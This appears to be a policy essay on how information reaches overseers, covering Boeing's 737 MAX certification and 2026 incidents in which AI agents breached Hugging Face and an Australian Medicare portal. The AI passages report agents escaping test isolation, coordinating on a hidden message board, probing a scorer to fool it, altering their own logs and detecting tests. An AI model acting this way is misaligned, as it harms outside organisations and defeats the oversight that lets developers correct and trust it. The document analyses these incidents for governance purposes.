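In the cases of the banks, cities and counties, the local actor was a public official. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the regulated company does the regulator's work. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

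The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how this arrangement worked for the 737 MAX in its final report of September 2020.

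The plane had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

People at Boeing had known for years about several parts of this problem. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the plane's horizontal stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

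The FAA received only part of this information. According to the House committee, Boeing did not pass on the result of the simulator test, even though some of its authorised representatives knew about it. Minutes of a 2013 company meeting record a concern that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and training, and a proposal to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

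The agency also had crucial information that did not reach the staff whose decisions depended on it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in a June 2020 timeline of the certification that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents explaining the 2016 change, but that the agency's flight-test staff knew of it. Key FAA certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, told the inspector general that they had not known.

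Money explains much of Boeing's silence. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training before they could fly the MAX. In a settlement with the Department of Justice in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements. The pilots' manuals then left MCAS out. (A jury acquitted the more senior of the two of fraud in 2022, so how far he was personally to blame remains disputed.)

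In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The representatives had expertise and access that an outside inspector would lack, but their employer stood to lose if they used both fully. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under much the same arrangement until the experiment there changed who paid them.

The FAA might still have failed if it had kept all the certification work for itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA set up with NASA and foreign aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. More formal authority would not have supplied that knowledge. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. After the first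 crash, the problem was no longer a lack of information. The agency's own analysis estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The MAX is also a single case that investigators studied because it went so badly. Delegated certification had produced many safe aircraft before it, and the investigations can't show how often delegation works. They do show where information stopped, which was in more than one place. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that keeps delegation but requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA more say over who may act as its representative, and forbids companies to interfere with those representatives' work.

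### Distance and allegiance

The table compares the cases on three features that might explain why local knowledge helped in some and not in others.

| Case | Could someone far away measure the key fact? | Did the local party gain by hiding or ignoring it? | Who bore the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank offices that closed | Only in part | Not much | Mostly people outside the bank |
| Chinese grain quotas | Yes, by checking the harvest | Yes, in either direction | Villagers in productive regions |
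| State bank examiners | Only in part | Yes, to protect local lending | Partly people outside the state |
| Chinese air readings | Yes, with a sensor | Yes | Mostly local residents |
| Brazilian rivers | Yes, with water samples | They gained by ignoring it | People downstream |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Only in part | Yes | Passengers and crew |

Remote measurement solved the information problem for China's air, where local reports turned out to be misleading. It would have helped less with the banks, because everyone can see a capital ratio without seeing the risk behind it. It would have shown the problem in Brazil's rivers clearly, but it would not have given any mayor a reason to fix it. An overseer that can measure something remotely therefore still needs to ask whether it is measuring what it cares about, and whether anyone with the power to act will do so.

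Cross-border harm alone does not seem to make local supervision a bad idea. A bank failure hurts depositors, insurers and other banks, yet federal examiners in nearby offices restrained banks better than those in distant ones. State examiners were also close to their banks, but were more lenient than federal examiners. This may be because they worked for state governments that cared about local lending, while federal examiners worked for a national agency. The cases are few and differ in many other ways, so this is only a conjecture, but it also fits Boeing, where the authorised representatives were as close to the facts as anyone could be but worked for the company.

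"Local" can refer to where people work or to whom they answer, and an overseer can choose these separately. There is a good case in most of these studies for placing people close to the facts, but a much weaker one for having them answer to a party with something to lose. For decisions about training and releasing frontier models, where the developer has the best information and the most money at stake, this favours an overseer's own staff working inside the company over company staff working on the overseer's behalf. The distinction matters less for rules about a clinic's use of a model, since a local health regulator has less reason to hide anything.

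Examiners' loyalties can also shift toward the banks they supervise. Lim and colleagues quote a 2013 report on the OCC's own supervision, in which the agency worried that examiners who stayed at one bank for many years could become too familiar with its managers. Rotating examiners regularly would reduce that risk, but each new examiner would have to start again in gathering the soft information that justified having someone at the bank.

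## Who knew what in the frontier AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 several frontier developers disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The dated records of two of these incidents, both involving OpenAI, show who knew what at each stage, as the investigations of the 737 MAX did.

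These few incidents are not a systematic sample, and they include only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Much of the evidence comes from the company whose agents were responsible. The incidents can show where information got stuck and for how long, but not how often that happens.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The dates below come from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August.

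| Date | What happened | Who knew what the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team, in part |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | The staff who responded |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | Responders, while their leaders understand only part of it |
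| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | No change |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | Hugging Face knows of the attack, but apparently not who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | No change |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who see no link to Hugging Face | OpenAI knows only about its own systems |
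| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both, since OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly | Everyone |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. But some of its staff had understood a good deal. In May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team saw both the messages between agents and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders also worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise in early July that this message board existed or how much it mattered. The information was in log entries, so anyone who had it could have sent it in an email.

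OpenAI has not fully explained why nobody did. One likely reason is that the June test asked agents to hack, so hacking did not look alarming. OpenAI also acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may have left staff unsure who should handle it.

Information about the software flaw did move quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised service, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security engineers have long had a custom of telling suppliers about flaws, and they know roughly how to do it. There was no similar custom for reporting that agents had started to organise among themselves.

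Part of the evidence was at Hugging Face. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes on 20 July, they found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both investigations. A central body with access to both sets of records might have made the connection a few days earlier, but even that would have been after the attack ended. Preventing the attack required acting on the warnings of May, June or early July, which were all inside OpenAI. An outside overseer would have helped only if OpenAI had been obliged to report such warnings or if the overseer had its own staff at OpenAI.

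To remedy this, OpenAI has centralised its incident response, with set triggers for escalation and named people who decide. It also now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff let the test run in June because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule. The company is thus sending more information to the centre while leaving the people nearest to a test with the power to stop it. That seems sensible when a needless pause wastes a few hours of computing and a missed attack can harm another company.

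OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had already been monitoring models' written reasoning, but had focused on internal coding rather than research tests.

### Three investigators from outside

On 29 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) announced an outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

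They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters because a company that thinks its agents are looking for the answers may protect the answers and leave the scorer as it is.

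METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After it pointed out gaps in what it had seen, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data. The investigators had taken one word for a phase of the agents' project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. After a single visit, they would have been mistaken about who was directing the other agents.

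OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It gave them seven questions and set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists what this left out: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm it, so everything the public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI itself.

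OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, except where noted.

METR took no payment, although it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It therefore did not have the financial tie that corrupted Gujarat's pollution auditors. But OpenAI still decides whether METR gets access next time. METR acknowledges it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its judgments in drafting and editing.

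Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. One wanted the law to require the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The complaint about scope is fair, but METR did more than relay OpenAI's account, since it contradicted the company on the agents' motives. In the formal models, METR would fall between a mediator who only passes on reports and an evaluator who runs its own tests, because it did its own analysis of records that the developer supplied.

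### The Medicare portal

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, a government agency, and the agency did not notice. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, got past the site's access controls and retrieved files that were not public. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

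The timeline below comes mainly from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Australia's parliament in November, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
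| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the country's signals intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard by now |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach |

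OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the event, counting from the American date. For the first 55 days, apparently nobody knew about it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it gave notice. The news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national AI safety institute.

The first delay ended largely by chance. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI found the intrusion during a review it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of test and training runs. Without that attack, OpenAI might have had no reason to search those records, and the Australian government would still not have known about the intrusion.

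OpenAI said of the second delay that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia also spent several days confirming the flaw before it told other agencies. Each organisation had a good reason to be sure before passing the news on, but each added to the total delay.

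The blog, citing a Guardian report, also states that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

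If the law had required OpenAI to notify a national incident office within three days of discovery, and that office had told everyone concerned the same day, the news would have reached the Prime Minister's office about 35 days sooner than it did, which was 93 days after the intrusion. The requirement would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery. That would have taken an earlier search of the developer's logs or better monitoring of the portal.

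### Who could have seen a pattern

Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their agents got into outside systems. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. By the summer, several companies had seen versions of the same problem, but each knew the details of only its own incidents.

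METR probably had the most complete view of the incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face investigation. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. It could compare incidents across companies because it dealt with several developers, but it could not make any of them change how they ran their tests.

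Testing contractors might also see patterns. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that OpenAI described other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A firm that tests models for several developers could notice the same weakness recurring in its clients' test environments. It could also be the source of that weakness if it sets up every client's tests the same way. In either case, it would normally owe each client confidentiality, so it might be the only party able to see the connection and yet be unable to tell the others.

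Lists of disclosed incidents probably make the delays look shorter than they are. If an agent broke into a system in June 2026 and nobody finds out until 2027, the incident is missing from every list drawn up in 2026. The lists also omit any incident that a developer has found and decided not to disclose.

### A central body that stopped publishing

A government body with its own testers can produce information that no developer has chosen to report, although it still needs access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models before release. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until June 2026, it tested models before release and published assessments of their abilities.

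That month, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing while the government implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to unnamed sources. The centre continued to test models internally. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share its findings with researchers and the public. Analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

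The American centre had trouble getting knowledge to the people who needed it, which is one of the two problems Hayek raised. After June, a hospital regulator that wanted to know what a new model could do had one fewer source, even though federal testers may have had the answer. Critics of central oversight mostly worry about the other problem, that local knowledge will not reach the centre.

The government's wider plans were not public either. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new federal process were confidential. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

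The centre also lost its leaders. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out Collin Burns in April after four days, over his ties to Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

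By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Some critics fear officials will now alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Other people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

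Both could turn out to be true. More influence would help the centre get access to models, but it would be much less useful if nobody could trust the results. Outsiders could check the centre's work when it was published, and without publication they cannot tell whether political pressure has changed anything.

CAISSI's annual budget of ten million dollars is also very small for the job. METR spent its $400,000 in computing credits on one brief investigation, mostly of a single week of agents' activity at one company. At that price, 25 such investigations would use up CAISSI's budget, leaving nothing for staff. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

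The centre's difficulties are weak evidence against central oversight in general, since the British institute is just as central and has much more money. But they do show that a central body can lack the capacity to gather information or the freedom to share what it learns.

### Who holds which information

The incidents suggest a rough division of the information that an overseer might want.

| Information | Who holds it | Can they send it? | Can someone else check it? |
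|---|---|---|---|
| Training records and internal test results | The developer, often in separate teams | Yes, but the volume is huge and some of it is commercially secret | Yes, with access to the original logs and the model |
| Conditions of use | Businesses and public bodies that use the model, and the developer in part | Partly, since settings are easy to record but working habits are not | Partly, by visiting and by comparing records |
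| Harm suffered | The victim, if it notices | Yes | Usually, by comparing the victim's records with the developer's |
| Classified threats | Intelligence and security agencies | Only to people with clearance | Hardly at all from outside |
| How a model will behave in untried conditions | Nobody | No | Only by running new tests |

Most of the information that failed to reach the leaders who needed it at OpenAI was in the first row. It was hard information, so no economic principle prevented it from reaching them. But there was far too much for anyone to read, and the agents had interfered with some of it. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made the record differ from what it had done. All the cases METR saw were small in scale, but an overseer that receives a developer's logs still needs to know whether the agents could have altered them.

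The conditions a model runs under can greatly change how it behaves. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, a central body could badly overestimate the danger to ordinary users by testing only a stripped-down version, or miss what happens inside the company by testing only the public one.

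Victims are often the first to know about harm, but the Medicare case shows that they may not know at all. The Associated Press also mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Detectives could find out the tip was wrong, but the developer would probably learn of it only if somebody told the company.

Classified information is the only kind that a central government body is clearly best placed to hold. According to Straight Arrow News, the Commerce Department cited national security in June when it made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. If such an order depends on secret intelligence, neither the company nor the public can judge whether it is justified. Using that intelligence may make an overseer's decisions more accurate, but few people will be able to spot its mistakes.

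### What nobody knew

Some of the missing information did not exist anywhere. OpenAI had set up its hacking tests to isolate agents from the internet, but had misjudged whether its models could get around that. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. According to METR, even the people who design such a test can't always easily tell whether a task has a solution.

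Hayek's shipper and estate agent know things that the planner does not. OpenAI's engineers knew more about their model than any outsider did, but they did not know how it would behave in a situation that nobody had foreseen. Neither delegating the decision to the developer nor requiring it to report everything it knew would have filled this gap.

Rost (2026) makes a similar distinction in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six arrangements for overseeing AI. An order to disclose can remove the obstacle when it is a trade secret, as with software that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. But some recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. The study is one person's rating of six cases and presents its conclusions as hypotheses, but this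 one is consistent with the experience at OpenAI, which had complete access and was still surprised.

Tests that examine every step an agent takes would help. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, and those methods would miss it.

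People cannot examine every step that thousands of agents take over days of work, so METR had to give much of its analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They quoted a passage in which one of these AI analysts described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the act sound more worrying than it was. METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had played down the deception on purpose.

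## Proposals for a central overseer and what only it could see

When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in June and July 2026, no American law put a single body in charge of frontier models. That was still true in December, although members of Congress had proposed several ways to do it. The European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August.

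Anderljung and colleagues proposed central oversight before these incidents, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that governments should set safety standards for frontier models, make developers register and report their activities, and perhaps require a licence before a company could deploy such a model. Most of the 2026 proposals keep the reporting and drop the licence, so their effectiveness depends largely on who receives the reports and what the recipients do with them.

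### What is visible only from the centre

A developer cannot learn some facts about severe risks, however well it knows its own model. According to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise or secure computing.

Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group can carry out every step in making a weapon except one. A developer tests whether its model could guide a beginner through the whole process, finds that it couldn't, and reasonably concludes that the model is safe. The agency cares only about the missing step, but it can't tell the developer which step that is without revealing what it knows about the group, so somebody with a security clearance has to run the test. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, similarly says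 that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, the news site MeriTalk reports.

A centre can also compare companies. In September ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders that voluntary self-reporting was not enough. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* records that they pointed to incidents at Anthropic and Meta similar to OpenAI's. Each company could honestly have called its own case an unusual accident, and only someone with all three accounts would have had reason to doubt that.

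The argument about races between developers is different, because it applies even when no one lacks information. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to spend two more months on testing. If both do, each gains 10. If only one does, it loses customers and gains only 5, while its rival gains 12. If neither does, accidents and public distrust leave each with 7. Each developer gains more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does (12 instead of 10 if the rival tests, 7 instead of 5 if it doesn't). Both therefore end up with 7 when they could have had 10, even if both know their models need more testing. An authority that made both of them wait would leave them better off, and it would need to know very little about either model.

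The companies seem to worry about something like this. In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Anthropic could adopt one part of his plan alone, by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The other parts needed coordination across the industry and with governments, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. President Trump dismissed the appeal and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would ruin them. His suspicion is reasonable, though a delay that applies to everyone wouldn't ruin the leading companies and might benefit them.

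### Seeing the same failure twice

Pooling reports matters most for failures too rare for one company to recognise. Suppose a failure occurs once in 50,000 sessions at each of five developers, and each developer reviews 20,000 sessions. Suppose also that nobody investigates a failure until they have seen it twice, because a single case looks like a fluke. Each developer would average 0.4 cases, so probably none of them would investigate. An overseer who received all five developers' reports would average two cases, which is enough to prompt an investigation.

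Each developer can expect 0.4 sightings. For events this rare, the chance that it gets at least two is

1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.06

The chance that at least one of the five developers gets two is 1 − 0.938⁵, or about 27%. If all the sightings go to one place, the expected number is 2, and the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.59

In roughly a third of cases, the pattern would be visible only in the pooled reports. This would give a central overseer an advantage that no single company could match, however skilled or honest.

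The advantage of pooling depends on developers reporting what they see. If they report only half of their sightings, the pool will receive one on average, and its chance of receiving two falls to 26%, which is no better than if five developers each read their own logs and shared nothing. An overseer that frightened developers into reporting half as much would therefore lose the entire advantage.

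The example also assumes that all five companies' models share the failure. If only one developer's models had it, at five times the rate, that developer would have a 59% chance of seeing it twice on its own, and pooling would add nothing. Shared failures are plausible because developers train their models in similar ways, but nobody knows how common they are.

Pooling reports also produces false patterns. If there were 100 harmless oddities, each as rare as the real failure, about 59 of them would turn up twice in the pooled reports, and someone would have to separate them from the real failure. That person would also have to notice that one company's "agent altered a log" was the same event as another's "unexpected file change". Standard forms make such matches easier, but they bring back the problem that Scott and Levy described, because anything without a box on the form is left out.

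### The proposals and their status

The main proposal in the House of Representatives has changed twice since June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released a 269-page discussion draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

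Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It would also need the signature of a president who has shown little enthusiasm for regulating AI.

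Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It too was in committee after the elections, before the winners had taken their seats. For now the federal government relies on an executive order of 2 June.

The table sets out who would decide and what they would hear. CAISI was the earlier name of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

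| Arrangement | Central body and its power | What reaches it | What stays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (June 2026, in force) | Federal agencies may test models before release | Whatever developers volunteer | The decision to release |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI receives reports and licenses private verifiers | Critical safety incidents | State laws on use and deployment |
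| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Critical incidents within 72 hours, and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Ordinary releases, and state laws on use, children and procurement |
| American AI Security Act (November bill) | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews models before release | The model, its training, its safety tests and the plans for release | Releases that follow the NSA's recommendations |
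| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI evaluates models and recommends changes | The model, and incidents involving deployed models | The decision to release, and state laws outside frontier safety |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | The European Commission can evaluate, restrict or recall a model | Documents on request, and serious incidents | Most supervision of particular uses |

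Other bills go further than this. Crowell & Moring describe one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act, however, would make the Commerce Department's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both acts without reconciling them, it would create rival central overseers.

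### What the Commerce Department would hear

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that check the largest developers. A developer would have 72 hours to report any of four kinds of critical safety incident: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

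Including the fourth kind improves on the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft left out models that use deception to escape their developer's monitoring. Outsiders can rarely see these incidents, so a central body will probably not learn of them unless developers have to report them.

It is less clear that the bill would have brought the warnings of May and June to the government's attention. The 72 hours begin when the developer has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs weeks before the company's leaders understood them, and lawyers would argue over whether the company had "learned" the facts by then. They would also argue over whether agents that reach the internet without permission are out of control, since the bill does not define loss of control.

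A second channel might have worked better. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. That would cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the summary could include only what the people writing it knew.

Information could also stop at the Under Secretary's desk. The bill tells this official to restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. Congress would get an annual report, from January 2028 at the latest, with anonymised and aggregated information. Nothing in the bill requires the Under Secretary to warn other developers that a failure has now appeared at two companies, or to tell an organisation that an agent has broken into its systems. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have complied with the bill by reporting to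 Washington while Australia waited. (If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.)

Members of the public could also send reports, which would give nurses, customers and a developer's own staff a way to reach the central overseer. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, so an understaffed office would presumably start with the developers' reports.

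The bill handles outside assessments more carefully. The private verifier's report on a very large developer would go to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's findings before anyone else saw them. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access, and the government could ask for the supporting material.

The verifier's task is hard because, under the bill, a developer has done enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Specialists can estimate parts of the risk, but the benefits depend on what thousands of clinics, schools and firms would do with the model, and Hayek thought a centre could not collect such dispersed knowledge. The verifier may therefore have to rely on the developer's estimate of the benefits, and the developer has an incentive to be optimistic.

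The emergency power has fewer problems of this sort. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on new findings. An order may apply to particular users, purposes or channels, so the Secretary could stop a company's hacking tests without affecting hospitals. This avoids much of the loss from treating different cases alike.

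At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order, which would give the company's engineers a chance to correct mistakes about their own model. This would be difficult when the information is classified, because the bill allows a classified annex for Congress but makes no such provision for the developer. A Secretary might therefore hesitate to act on secret evidence, even though access to it is supposed to be a central overseer's special strength.

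The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, a rule that is likely to become outdated. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the overseer could foresee the problem but would need a new law to respond.

The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A single set of questions is a risky way to gather information about a technology that surprises its own developers. If the federal form omitted something, no state could require developers to report it. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, but the bill as introduced has no time limit.

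Trahan now proposes what Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls floor preemption, under which states could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. Developers would have more paperwork as a result. She released an outline on 19 November, but her office had not published the full text by the end of the month.

The two sides agree more about severe risks than this dispute suggests. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption. Fiefia would keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Oates would have divided these responsibilities in much the same way.

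### Testing before release

The June executive order (number 14409, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026, in *AI*) set up voluntary reviews. Charlie Bullock, in Lawfare, describes an NSA-led programme to evaluate models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

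A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. In the disclosure model, its silence would reveal that expectation, but only if the overseer can respond to silence, which it can't do under the order.

The American AI Security Act would make the reviews compulsory. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This is close to a veto, and it applies to the kind of harm for which the formal models support one.

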